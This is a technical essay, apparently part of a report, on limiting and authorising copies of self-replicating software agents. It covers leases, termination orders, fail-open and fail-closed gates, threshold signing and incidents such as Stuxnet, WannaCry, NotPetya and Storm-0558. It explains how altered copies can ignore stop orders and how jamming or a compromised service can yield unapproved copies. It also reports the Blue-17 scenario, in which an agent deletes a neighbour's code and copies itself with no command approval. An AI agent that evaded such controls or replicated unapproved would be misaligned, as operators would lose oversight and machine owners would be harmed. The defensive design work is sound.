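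Even short leases require much less traffic than asking permission for every action. If each of the 10,000 copies takes one action a second, individual checks would require 10,000 requests a second, while ten-second leases would require 1,000. Gray and Cheriton calculated a similar reduction for files, using a mathematical model and a record of file use on one workstation. Ten-second leases would cut the traffic for keeping files consistent to 10% of its level without leases. Total server traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so longer leases would reduce it little further.

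A workstation that renews its file leases before they expire keeps doing so even when nobody is using the files. Similarly, an idle copy that renews automatically keeps its place under the cap. The service could require each copy to report some work before it renews the lease, although a copy could invent the report.

Gray and Cheriton proposed that a file server regularly broadcast a single message extending all leases on files that many workstations use and that rarely change. To change a file, the server would leave it out of the next broadcast and wait for the old leases to expire. An authorisation service could similarly broadcast a signed statement that all copies of a program may run for another ten minutes. One message would replace 10,000 requests, and the service could stop every compliant copy by not sending the next message. But without a request from each copy, the service would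 lose the count it needs to enforce a cap.

### Termination messages

Waiting for leases to expire may be too slow if copies are causing damage. A termination message can stop them within seconds. Bontchev expected such messages to reach every copy quickly and reliably in his scheme for signed invitations, provided the copies spread and received updates only through one network. For ordinary viruses, which have no such channel, he described recalling every copy of a faulty version as "almost untreatable".

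A central service would sign and date the order and name the copies it applies to, so that nobody could forge it or reuse it months later to stop copies that the owner wants to keep.

A copy on a laptop that is switched off will miss the order. The service can repeat the order for as long as such copies might return, or the program can check for orders each time it starts, before doing anything else. Leases provide a second defence, because a copy that misses the order also fails to renew its lease. But a copy with altered code can ignore both the order and the expiry date.

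Stored approvals also delay revocation, as with Aitel's DNS lookups. If a database stores an approval for five minutes, a copy can keep using the database for up to five minutes after the service revokes the copy's credential. Gray and colleagues had this problem in D'Agents, where each agent's environment stored the resource managers' decisions. When an administrator changed a rule, every running agent needed a message to discard the old decisions, and the researchers had not yet worked out how to send these messages efficiently.

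They also found it difficult to withdraw a permission that an agent was already using. An agent needs a lot of extra code to handle suddenly losing access to an open file. They considered it simpler to terminate the agent or send it home.

### Confirming that all copies have stopped

After sending a termination message, the operator needs to know whether the copies have stopped. Suppose the service has 10,000 registered copies and receives 9,990 signed acknowledgements. Each acknowledgement shows that something with the copy's key received the order, but the copy sends it before stopping and might keep running. The ten silent copies may have crashed, lost their connection or ignored the order. The service can stop counting them once their leases expire, but they may still be running.

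To get better evidence, the operator has to inspect the machines. A trusted helper program or the owner of a data centre can list the programs running on each one. These lists can also miss copies, because a hostile machine can give a false list and a backup may contain a copy that someone will start later. Any lease saved with that copy will probably have expired by then, so services that check leases will refuse the copy.

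Each Telescript region put a mark, called a brand, on every agent that entered it and on any agent created as a result. An operator could have used the brand to find all of an intruder's descendants in the region. General Magic noted that brands made such tracking possible but did not supply a program to do it. An agent that moved to another region received a new brand there, so an operator could not trace related agents across regions by brand alone.

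Checking a random sample of machines takes less work than checking all of them, but it can miss copies when only a few remain. A sample of 300 out of 10,000 machines has about a 95% chance of including at least one with a copy if 100 machines have one, but only a 3% chance if a single machine does. Even inspecting all 10,000 would not reveal a copy on a machine that the operator does not know about.

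## When the authorisation service cannot be reached

Sometimes an agent requests permission to copy itself and gets no reply, because a cable has broken, the service has crashed or an attacker is jamming the radio link. The designer has to decide in advance whether the gate will then refuse the copy (fail closed) or allow it (fail open).

If the gate fails closed, it harms the people who rely on the agents. A company cannot add instances when traffic rises, and a machine whose agent has crashed stays without one. If running copies need leases, they also stop as their leases expire. If the gate fails open, the agents' users may notice nothing, but it harms the owners of machines that receive copies the service would have refused. Some of these owners may have no connection with the agents.

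An attacker can exploit either choice by blocking access to the service. If the service fails closed, its owner cannot replace damaged agents, and if it fails open, an agent under the attacker's control can copy itself freely. Blocking is usually much easier than forging an approval, because it takes only radio noise or a flood of traffic, while forging requires the service's signing key.

The choice can differ between requests. Extending the lease of a running copy does not increase the number of copies, so allowing it during an outage is less risky than allowing a new copy.

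### Blue-17 and its silent command node

Military networks are a hard case, because an enemy will try to cut them. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019), in *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, describe an imaginary agent called Blue-17 that defends a device on a battlefield, such as an Android phone. A command node manages Blue-17 and its neighbours, Blue-19 and Blue-23. The researchers, at the US Army Research Laboratory, chose the times below only to illustrate the sequence:

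1. At 0.2 seconds, Blue-17 notices suspicious activity by Red-35, an enemy program that has entered its device.
2. At 0.22 seconds, it asks the command node for instructions. The enemy is disrupting communications, and no answer comes.
3. At 3 seconds, it asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 for advice. Both receive the message, but Blue-17 hears nothing back and stops waiting at 10 seconds.
4. At 12 seconds, it acts alone and confines Red-35 to a decoy environment, where it can watch what the attacker does.
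5. At 23 seconds, a late reply arrives from Blue-23. The signature on it is invalid, and Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 may be compromised.
6. At 28 seconds, it quarantines or destroys Blue-23's code.
7. At 28.3 seconds, it sends a fresh copy of itself to Blue-23's device. The software that manages containers there authenticates the package and lets it overwrite the old agent.

Blue-17 asks the command node how to deal with Red-35, but never asks for permission to copy itself. The receiving device is an enforcement point because it checks the package, but it doesn't need central approval.

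Suppose the container software also requires a signed token from the command node, and fails closed. The first 28 seconds are the same, but the device then refuses the copy because it arrives without a token. Blue-17 has already disabled Blue-23, so the device has no defender until the link returns, which puts the soldiers who depend on it at risk. A better gate would cover the deletion as well as the copy, so that Blue-17 could not remove an agent it had no permission to replace. The device could also restore its original agent from a protected local copy, without needing one from a neighbour.

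If the container software instead waits ten seconds for the command node and then fails open, the new agent arrives at about 38 seconds. This is the better result if Blue-17 is sound and its diagnosis is right. But if an attacker controls Blue-17, the same rule lets the attacker take over Blue-17's neighbour. If every captured device then captured another every 38.3 seconds, the attacker would hold 1,024 devices after ten rounds, in less than six and a half minutes.

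The attacker may not need to capture an agent. An invalid signature does not prove that Blue-23 sent the message, because anyone can send a message in Blue-23's name with an invalid signature. A damaged transmission can also make a signature invalid. An enemy who jams the command node and sends one bad message could therefore trick Blue-17 into destroying a healthy neighbour. Failing closed would prevent this only if the gate covered deletion.

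### NATO's case against relying on a centre

De Lucia and colleagues' scenario also appears in a longer report, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), by a NATO research group that worked on such agents from 2016 to 2019. The group describes an architecture for these agents and states that none yet had all the abilities it wanted.

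Kott and colleagues consider a single vehicle, ship or drone with at least one compromised computer on board. Usually, local sensors would send data to a centre, where experts and powerful software would find the malware and remove it remotely. But the enemy may jam the link, or the crew may have to keep radio silence to avoid detection. Kott and colleagues conclude that central defence is "often infeasible" under these conditions. A crew is unlikely to have the time or skill to find and remove the malware, and a drone has no crew, so an agent on board must be able to act without help.

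In one procedure, an agent that needs a decision, for example on whether to delete a suspicious application, sends a question to the command node. If it receives an authenticated reply, it checks whether it can carry out the order and reports the result. If it receives no reply, it decides for itself.

Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, extends the argument to civilian machines such as self-driving cars and industrial robots. Sophisticated malware may begin by cutting or faking a machine's communications with its monitoring centre. Faking the link is worse than cutting it, because the agent may not know that it has lost contact, in which case its rule for outages never takes effect. Signed replies prevent a forger from granting permission, but the forger can still block genuine replies.

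The argument for local defence is strong, but it does not show that copying must be local too, since Blue-17 could confine Red-35 without copying itself. Kott and colleagues would allow an agent to copy itself only under "exceptional and well-specified conditions of military necessity", and only from one friendly computer to another. They argue that earlier criticism of "good viruses" does not apply to such an agent, because the agent spreads only under explicit conditions and only to authorised, cooperating machines.

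This answer holds only if something enforces the conditions while the command node is out of contact. The group's own material shows how easily an agent can break such a condition. The main report allows destructive actions only on the computer where the agent resides, but in the scenario reprinted in its appendix, Blue-17 destroys Blue-23's code on another device.

Kott and colleagues also justify the risk that an agent will damage friendly systems by comparing it with the death or destruction the enemy might cause if the agent did nothing. That comparison can favour failing open on a battlefield, but it gives little support to a company that wants its agents to keep multiplying during an outage, because pausing replication usually only slows the service.

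### Approval by neighbouring nodes

De Lucia and colleagues suggest several ways to control where an agent spreads. One is to require a certain number of nodes to approve each transfer to a new device. The agent then wouldn't need the command node, and a single captured agent could not approve its own copies. Threshold signing can combine the approvals into one signature that the receiving device can check.

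Requiring more approvals makes it harder for an attacker to authorise a copy, but it also makes copying more vulnerable to outages. If a copy needs approval from *k* out of *n* nodes, copying remains possible with up to *n* − *k* nodes unreachable, and an attacker needs to control *k* nodes to approve a copy. With ten nodes and four required approvals, six nodes can be unreachable, but an attacker needs to control only four. Raising the requirement to eight means the attacker must control eight nodes, but copying stops if three are unreachable.

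Requiring only a low number of approvals causes another problem when jamming splits a network. If the ten nodes separate into two groups of five, each group can find four approvals. Both may then authorise the last copy allowed under a cap, because neither has a record of what the other has approved. Requiring six approvals prevents this, since two groups of six would need 12 nodes, but then neither group of five can authorise any copies.

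Peer approval would have helped little in the Blue-17 scenario. Blue-17 received no useful answer from either neighbour, so a rule requiring two approvals would have blocked the copy. Under a rule requiring only one, a compromised Blue-23 could have approved it.

Peers may also approve a bad request in good faith, since they may know nothing about the requesting agent except what it tells them. If they all run the same software, one flaw can compromise them all. The designer also has to decide whether new copies can vote. If they can, an attacker who controls three of the four votes needed only has to get one honest peer to approve one new copy, which then supplies the fourth vote for every later request.

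### Boundary rules and self-destruction

De Lucia and colleagues also suggest giving the agent rules for recognising when it has left its intended network. Detecting that it has left triggers mandatory removal or a self-destruct sequence. The agent can apply these rules without contacting anyone, so they still work when the command node is unreachable.

The first difficulty is locating the boundary. Battlefield devices move, and their connections change often. They may also operate in a city where most of the computers belong to civilians and some of those are under enemy control. A rule based on network addresses can fail because a stranger's network can use the same private addresses, a problem Aitel met with nematodes. A rule based on the device's cryptographic identity is stronger, but an enemy who captures a working device also captures its identity, so the device still counts as friendly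 under the rule.

The rule also detects a transfer only after it has happened. Suppose a copy checks its location once a minute and can make another copy in 28.3 seconds, as in the scenario. It can make two copies before its first check, and the first of these can make another. An unaltered agent can avoid most of this delay by checking before it copies and again as soon as a new copy starts.

An attacker can remove a self-destruct routine, like any other check inside the program. Having someone else delete the agent is more reliable, but the operator may have no access to a machine outside the boundary. An enemy who learns which signs an agent uses to judge that it is out of bounds can fake them inside the friendly network, causing healthy agents to delete themselves and leave their devices undefended. Kott reserves self-destruction for exceptional cases with no other safe option, and also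 mentions contacting a human controller or switching to a fail-safe mode.

De Lucia and colleagues write that the combined effects of these controls need more research, and they suggest adapting studies of how to limit malware in mobile networks. They report no tests of the controls.

### Stuxnet's built-in limits

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, gives some evidence of how limits built into a program work in practice. De Lucia and colleagues cite it and the Morris worm as examples of software that spread beyond its intended network.

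Analysts at the security company Symantec found two limits in the version of the Stuxnet worm discovered in 2010. The worm deleted itself from a USB stick once the stick had infected three computers, and it was programmed not to infect any more machines after 24 June 2012. Neither limit required contact with a server, so both could work on the machines the worm was meant to reach, which were cut off from the Internet.

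The limits did not keep the worm near its target. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. The limit of three applied to each stick, not to the total number of infections. Even if each infected computer passed the worm to only one stick, and each stick infected three more computers, ten generations would produce more than 88,000 infections. Stuxnet also spread across local networks by methods that the count on the stick did not cover.

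Stuxnet's expiry date applied to every copy of the worm, but it fell two years after the worm was discovered. An earlier date would have reduced the spread but given the attackers less time to reach the centrifuges. The date depended on each computer's clock, so a machine with its clock set back could still run the worm. Stuxnet's limits suggest that an expiry date can end an agent's spread without any communication, but that a limit on the number of copies restricts the population only if it covers every route of infection and every descendant.

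### WannaCry's web address

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded payment, appeared on 12 May 2017 and entered Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing software. Before doing anything else, each new copy tried to reach a long, meaningless web address. It stopped if it got a reply, and otherwise encrypted the computer's files and looked for more machines to infect.

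Nobody had registered the address, so at first no copy received a reply. That afternoon, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address in the code and registered it for about $10. New copies then received a reply and shut down, but files that the worm had already encrypted stayed encrypted. Hutchins said that he routinely registered addresses that malware contacts, to track infections, and that he learned only afterwards that he had halted the outbreak.

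WannaCry's check failed open, meaning that a copy spread unless it got a reply from the address. Even after somebody registered the address, copies kept spreading on some company networks, where computers could reach the web only through a proxy server that the check did not use. Attackers also tried to knock the address offline with floods of traffic, which would have let new copies spread again. If WannaCry had needed a reply before spreading, it would not have spread until somebody registered the address.

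The check also had no authentication, which fortunately let a stranger stop a criminal's worm. In a legitimate system, the same lack of authentication would let anyone who gained control of the address shut down every agent. The owner can prevent this by having copies accept only signed replies, but signing does not help a copy that receives no reply.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

An authorisation service can also fail without being attacked. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and software services, uses a program, Service Control, to check that each request from a customer's program is authorised and within its quota. Service Control failed during an outage described in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) by Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer. Ventrata's account reproduces the incident report in which Google explained how the program failed.

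On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control that could not handle missing data. The region-by-region rollout did not reveal the fault, because the new code would run only after a particular kind of policy change. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone entered such a change with some fields left blank. The system copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

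Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had an emergency switch for the new check, and within 40 minutes of the start they had used it everywhere. Smaller regions then began to recover. In us-central1, one of the largest, so many Service Control tasks restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database. Engineers had to slow the restarts, and full recovery there took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some products took longer. *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a record from the outage tracker Pingoru, lists the incident as lasting 7 hours and 27 minutes from start to official resolution.

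Copies waiting for an authorisation service could cause the same kind of overload. In the earlier example, 10,000 copies with ten-minute leases send about 17 requests a second. If all of them lost contact and retried every second, they would send 10,000 a second. Google plans to make its systems wait a random, increasing time between attempts, and the same method would spread out the agents' requests.

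The outage also took down the system Google uses to inform customers, so Google first reported the problem publicly about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. If an operator's authorisation service and monitoring share the same infrastructure, one outage could stop the gate and leave the operator unable to count copies.

According to BTW Media, Google reported that the failure did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources. An application could continue its existing work but have trouble when it needed a new instance or a credential decision. A gate that fails closed only for new copies would have a similar effect.

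Google's main remedy was to divide Service Control into separate parts and make it fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. Failing open is reasonable for quotas, because if a customer exceeds a limit for an hour, Google loses some money or capacity and can correct the account later. An extra copy of an agent may be much harder to undo. A designer could also separate the checks, letting the quota check fail open and the check for new copies fail closed.

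The failure of another Google service had the opposite effect. On 27 February 2026, a faulty configuration change disrupted the safety filter that supports all of Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reports that customers received more errors than usual for 1 hour and 58 minutes. If the filter had failed open, the queries that returned errors would have gone through unscreened.

### Ways to continue during an outage

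A designer can refuse every copy, allow every copy, or let some copying continue within limits. One way to compare these options is by the number of copies each would allow that the service would have refused.

Suppose an attacker takes over one agent just as the service fails, and the outage lasts 160 minutes, the time us-central1 took to recover. The agent and each of its copies can make another copy every ten minutes. A working service would refuse to authorise any of these copies.

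| Arrangement | Unauthorised copies in 160 minutes | What limits the number |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | 0 | No approval, no copy |
| Fail open | 65,535 | The number of machines the copies can reach |
| Stored approval for this agent, valid for another 30 minutes | 3 | The expiry time and the named parent |
| Stored approval that also covers its descendants, valid for another 30 minutes | 7 | The expiry time |
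| Grace period of 60 minutes for all copying | 63 | The end of the grace period |
| Regional server with 40 copies left in its quota | 40 | The quota |
| Advance allowance of five single-use tokens | 5 | The number of tokens |

These figures assume that the receiving machines enforce the limits. If only the agent's own code enforces them, an altered agent can ignore them, and every row then gives the same result as failing open.

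A receiving machine can store an earlier approval and rely on it during short interruptions, but this cached permission delays revocation. The possible damage depends on what the approval covers as well as when it expires. An approval for "this agent and its descendants" allows exponential growth until it expires, unlike one for a single named copy, which can be used only once.

A grace period keeps permissions valid for a fixed time after they would normally lapse. It allows no new copies if it applies only to the leases of running copies, but if it applies to copying, the number can grow quickly. In the example, doubling the period from 60 to 120 minutes raises the total from 63 to 4,095. If each new copy starts its own 60-minute period when it first fails to reach the service, the population can continue indefinitely. Giving every descendant the same deadline, counted from the service's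 last signed message, prevents this.

Regional servers let agents obtain fresh decisions when a distant centre is unreachable. If a regional server received notice of the compromise before losing contact, it can refuse every request from the attacker's agent. Otherwise, it may approve copies until its quota runs out. Each server needs a fixed quota of its own, because five servers that each apply a global cap of 200 could together allow 1,000 copies.

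Regional servers also have to fail independently. In June 2025, Google had a separate Service Control in every region, but they all ran the same faulty code and received the same faulty data within seconds. Google now intends to spread such data gradually, with time to detect errors. This would make a simultaneous outage in all regions less likely, but cancelled permissions would stay valid for longer in the regions updated last, unless cancellations were sent separately.

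A failure can also spread between physically separate sites. On 20 October 2026, one of the three zones in Google's UK region lost power, and a wrongly configured controller did not start the backup generators. The other two zones still had power, but work moved from the failed zone filled their spare capacity, and some of the region's control systems still depended on components in the failed zone. Google Cloud reports errors and delays across the region, and a total disruption of 6 hours and 8 minutes. A regional authorisation server needs enough capacity to handle a neighbouring server's requests, and must be able to make decisions without information from that server.

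An advance allowance is a batch of copying permissions that the service issues before an outage. Its advantage is that the limit doesn't depend on how long the outage lasts. Five single-use tokens allow five copies whether the outage lasts ten minutes or ten days, so an attacker gains no extra copies by jamming the connection for longer. Each token has to name a receiving machine that keeps its own record, because there is no central record during the outage to catch a token used twice. The owner therefore has to guess in advance which machines will need a copy.

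For Blue-17's network, the total allowance would matter more than each agent's share. Suppose each of 1,000 agents carried two tokens that worked on any device. An attacker who captured one agent could use its tokens to take over two neighbours, seize their tokens and continue until they controlled every device. If the commander issued only 20 tokens for the whole network, an attacker who captured them all could make at most 20 copies, provided that no two devices accepted the same token. But the network could then replace at most 20 damaged agents before it regained contact with the command node.

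## When the authorisation service is compromised

If an attacker has compromised the authorisation service, agents may get a wrong answer with a valid signature, rather than no answer as in an outage. Every machine that trusts the service will act on that wrong answer.

The attacker could approve unlimited copies, because the service keeps the count. If the service also distributes code, they could send an altered program to every copy. They could stop all the copies with a termination order or by refusing to renew leases. They could also read the record of where the agents run, which on a battlefield would show which devices have a defender.

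### Stolen keys, captured servers and insiders

What an attacker can do depends on how they compromise the service. Someone who steals only the signing key can make valid grants on their own computer. They cannot read or change the service's records, but the forged grants will not appear in those records.

An attacker who takes over the server can have it sign whatever they want, even if the key is in a security chip that never releases it. They can also read and change the records and delete evidence. Once the owner regains control of the server, the attacker can no longer make new grants unless they have stolen the key, which remains useful until every machine stops accepting it.

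A dishonest insider, such as an administrator, can issue an extra grant without breaking in, and it may go unnoticed among thousands of legitimate ones. An honest-but-curious operator follows the protocol but studies the information that passes through the service.

Syros and colleagues assume that SAGA's central service, the Provider, follows the protocol, that secret keys stay secret, and that nobody can tamper with the registers of users and agents. These assumptions exclude stolen keys, captured servers and insiders who break the rules. They still allow for a Provider that follows the protocol but tries to learn from the data it handles. The registers contain each agent's owner, device and network address, and the Provider learns who wants to contact whom whenever it hands out a one-time key, but it does not see the messages.

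### Attacks by a compromised Provider

Laws and colleagues dropped the assumption that the Provider is honest. They built a version of SAGA that runs on several machines, then carried out 16 attacks from inside it. Some attacks blocked permitted contact between agents or allowed forbidden contact, and others leaked private data.

Several of the attacks would undermine control over copies. The Provider can tell a user that it has deactivated an agent but leave the agent active. It can also give an agent more one-time keys than the contact policy allows. The owner of the receiving agent signs each key, so the attacker can use only keys that the owner has already uploaded.

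SAGA is designed to use an outside certificate authority, but in the version Syros and colleagues tested, the authority ran as part of the Provider. An attacker who controlled both could certify a false key in a user's name and register agents as that user.

Laws and colleagues tested three kinds of defence. The strongest runs the Provider on several servers that have to agree on every operation. Tolerating *f* dishonest servers takes 3*f* + 1 servers, so tolerating one takes four. This prevents the attacks that falsify or block operations, but the system handled the most common requests at only about 1% of ordinary SAGA's rate. It added about 2.5 seconds to each test task, compared with about a third of a second for the lighter defences.

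Monitoring is one of the lighter defences. The cloud operator compares every request and reply with the resulting changes in the database. With monitoring, SAGA kept about 95% of its capacity, and the operator detected every attack in the test after a short delay.

The other is auditing, which kept about 85%. Users send the Provider requests to which they know the right answer. For example, an auditor deactivates one of their own agents and then checks whether it is still reachable. If a fraction α of the Provider's actions are corrupt, and auditors make *m* checks every δ seconds and recognise every corrupt action they check, the average time to detection is δ/(1 − (1 − α)^*m*). With four checks every 15 seconds, this is about 20 seconds if 30% of actions are corrupt, and just over an hour if 0.1% are.

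The formula assumes that the attacker treats auditors like everyone else, and the test attacks did hit all users alike. But someone who wants extra copies of their own agent needs to break the rules only for that agent, and can answer every auditor correctly. Monitoring could detect this if the cloud operator is honest. Neither auditing nor monitoring would detect grants that a thief signs elsewhere with a stolen key.

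### The Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 used forged tokens to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft (2023) announced in July that the group had made the tokens with an "acquired" consumer signing key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major cyber incidents, investigated further and published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group, which the Board links to China, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

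Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer email accounts. It should not have worked for the accounts of companies and government departments. But Microsoft had started to publish the keys for both kinds of account in one list, without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart. Its email service therefore accepted either kind of key, and the group could open almost any mailbox on it.

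The key should also have been retired in March 2021, as Microsoft had planned, but the company delayed. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to the procedure. It had no automatic warning about old keys that were still active.

The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the forgeries, because it paid extra for a log of access to its mailboxes and had written its own rule to search the log for anomalies. By the end of June, Microsoft had invalidated the key and cleared stored credentials that depended on it. The group turned to phishing almost immediately, a sign that its tokens no longer worked.

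Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how the group got the key. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft still did not know how or when the theft happened.

A central issuer of copying permissions could fail in the same way. A mistake in any program that checks the grants can let the issuer's key authorise more than the issuer intended. The issuer's records may not reveal a forgery, because the forger does not use the issuer's system. The owners of the receiving machines may be best placed to notice it, if they have logs.

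Invalidating the key shut Storm-0558 out because the group needed working tokens to continue reading email. But a copy of a replicating agent that starts with a forged grant and has its complete program can keep running after the issuer cancels the key.

### The M.E.Doc update server

Many Ukrainian companies used the accounting program M.E.Doc to send tax information to the government. The program regularly contacted an update server to look for new versions. On 27 June 2017, attackers used this system to distribute NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017), an official alert, records that the US government attributes NotPetya to the Russian military. In *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against six military intelligence officers. In the indictment,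 which contains accusations rather than findings, the U.S. Department of Justice describes the attack as follows:

1. The attackers gained access to M.E.Doc's code and altered update files on 14 April, 15 May and 21 June.
2. Computers that installed an altered update collected the official registration numbers of the companies using the program and attached them to requests to the update server.
3. On 27 June, from 12:14 to 15:31 Moscow time, the attackers rerouted the server's traffic to a server of their own in France. Computers that asked for an update received NotPetya.
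4. NotPetya spread from these computers to others on connected networks, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows.

Analysts at the security company ESET had found the altered module soon after the attack. WeLiveSecurity's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) explains that the module communicated only through M.E.Doc's normal update checks, so it never had to contact a suspicious outside server. The analysts had not examined the update server, but they thought the attackers had probably installed software on it to recognise requests from compromised machines.

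Health-ISAC's *H-ISAC Threat Intel Committee Advisory on Improved Petya* (2017), a warning to healthcare organisations, reports that an attacker had already used the server in May to distribute another malicious program, XData. The day after the NotPetya attack, the company's main website still contained a back door.

Three victims named or described in the indictment together lost nearly $1 billion. One was Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, which NotPetya reached through a connection to another organisation's infected network. The group lost the use of some of its most important computer systems for about a week.

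The case shows how much an attacker can do through a channel that machines already trust. The attackers could also tell from the registration numbers which organisations had installed the altered file, much as an intruder could tell from an authorisation service's records where agents run.

NotPetya entered networks through M.E.Doc's update server but did not need the server to spread further, so shutting it down would not have stopped the copies already spreading. The server distributed updates but did not control whether a program could copy itself. For gated replication, this suggests a particular danger in letting one service both approve copies and distribute their code, because an attacker who controls that service can send out a version of the agent that no longer requests approval.

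### Separate roles and offline keys

The Update Framework, an open specification for software updates, limits this danger by dividing signing among several keys. The root key signs a list of the valid keys for every other job. The targets key signs the fingerprints of approved files. The snapshot key signs a list of the current versions, so an attacker cannot combine old and new files. The timestamp key signs a short-lived statement identifying the latest list, so a computer can notice if someone keeps sending it an old one.

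The timestamp key has to be on a connected server because it signs new statements often. The owner can store the root and targets keys offline, for example in a safe, and take them out only to approve new software or replace another key. An intruder on the server can then withhold updates, but cannot approve an altered program.

An authorisation service could sign the agent's code with an offline key and each copy's approval with an online key. The receiving machine would check both signatures. An attacker who took over the server holding the online key could approve more copies of the genuine program but could not distribute a changed one.

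Offline keys are less effective at limiting the number of copies, because the service signs grants all day and needs an online key to do so. The owner could use the offline key to sign a quota for each receiving machine. The machines would then refuse copies beyond their quotas, even if an attacker had the online key.

An offline signature can stop an attacker who only reroutes traffic. But the M.E.Doc attackers allegedly had access to the program's code, and if a company signs an altered file without noticing the changes, that file will have a valid signature.

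### Key rotation

Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful. If the service changes its key every 90 days, a thief who steals one at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average. Storm-0558 used a key that was about seven years old. Replacing keys does not help if the thief can still access the server and steal the next one.

To avoid an interruption, the service publishes the new public key before it starts signing with the new private one. Receiving machines accept both keys until the last grant signed with the old key has expired. With ten-minute leases, they need to accept the old key for only ten minutes after the switch.

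After a key is stolen, the owner cannot wait for the old grants to expire, because some may be forgeries. The machines have to reject the old key immediately, and every legitimate copy then needs a new grant at the same time. If the service cannot handle that many requests, its operators have an incentive to delay replacing the key. Microsoft similarly stopped replacing its keys after an outage. Replacing keys automatically in normal times lets staff find such problems before an emergency.

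### Public logs of grants

A receiving machine can also refuse any grant that does not appear in a public log. Major web browsers apply a similar rule to website certificates. A thief with the service's signing key would then have to publish each forged grant before using it, whereas the tokens Storm-0558 forged left no such record with the issuer. The service could check the log against its own records for forgeries.

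The log must prevent anyone from removing an entry unnoticed. It computes a hash (a fingerprint) of each entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until a single hash represents the whole log. Changing or deleting any entry changes the final hash. Proving that a grant is among a million entries takes only about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

A dishonest log operator could still show one version of the log to receiving machines and another to auditors. Auditors can detect this if they and the receiving machines exchange the final hashes each has received.

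Logging does not stop a forged grant, so somebody has to read the log and act on it. If the service normally approves 200 copies a day and 5,000 entries appear in one day, the problem is obvious. A single wrongful grant, however, may be recognisable only to the owner of the agent or of the receiving machine.

A fully readable log would also show everyone where the agents run. To avoid this, the log can contain a hash of each grant combined with a secret random number. The public can then count the grants, and people who know the random number can check their own.

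### Threshold signing

Threshold signing requires at least *k* of *n* independent signers to produce a valid signature, so an attacker who compromises one signer cannot forge a grant.

One way to share a key with a threshold of three is to use a curve f(*x*) = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², where the key is *a*, the value at *x* = 0, and each signer holds the value at a different non-zero *x*. Three points determine the curve, but two reveal nothing about *a*. Suppose *a* = 7, *b* = 3 and *c* = 2, and all results are remainders after division by 11. The values at 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 10 and 1. Anyone with all three can compute 3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 1 = −26, which leaves the remainder 7. In threshold signing, the signers use a related method to combine partial signatures without revealing their values. If they also generate the key together, the complete key never exists on any machine.

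Suppose there are five signers. At any given moment, each has a 0.02 probability of being compromised and a 0.05 probability of being unavailable, and these events are independent. If a grant needs three signatures, an attacker can forge one when at least three signers are compromised:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

The service cannot issue a grant when at least three signers are unavailable. The same formula with 0.05 and 0.95 gives about 0.0012. The table shows the result for each threshold:

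| Signatures required | Probability of forgery | Probability of blockage |
|---|---|---|
| One signer alone | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.096 | 0.0000003 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.0038 | 0.00003 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00008 | 0.0012 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0000008 | 0.023 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.000000003 | 0.23 |

Requiring signatures from three of the five signers makes both forgery and outages less likely than relying on one signer. Requiring all five makes the risk of forgery negligible, but the service would be unable to approve copies almost a quarter of the time.

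Compromised signers can also refuse to sign. If they always refuse, each signer fails to sign with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069, and the chance of blockage with a threshold of three rises from 0.0012 to about 0.003.

The owner can choose a different threshold for stopping copies. If any one signer can order all agents to stop, the order almost always gets through, but there is a 0.096 chance that an attacker can issue it. Requiring two signatures reduces that chance to 0.0038 and leaves only a 0.00003 chance that too few signers are available in an emergency.

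Adding signers does not protect the service's records. If each of the five signers keeps a full list of where agents run, an attacker can read it by compromising any one of them. The probability that at least one is compromised is again 0.096, almost five times the risk with a single server. Laws and colleagues note that their replicated Provider does not prevent leaks of private data.

### Shared software and shared administrators

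These figures depend on the signers failing independently. Suppose half of each signer's 0.02 risk comes from a flaw in software that all five use, so that an attacker compromises them all at once with probability 0.01. The probability of forgery is then about 0.01, whether the threshold is three signatures or all five. With a threshold of three, that is roughly 130 times the figure for independent signers.

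A shared administrator has a similar effect. If one person can log in to three of the signers, an attacker who steals that person's password can approve any copy. Signers that share a cloud provider, power supply or code are also likely to fail together, as Google Cloud's regions did in June 2025.

The signers also need independent sources of information. If all five look up the number of running copies in one database, an attacker who lowers that number can get every signature on a grant that exceeds the cap without compromising any signer. Each signer should keep its own count and check the request itself, which takes more time and requires the signers to agree on the order of requests.

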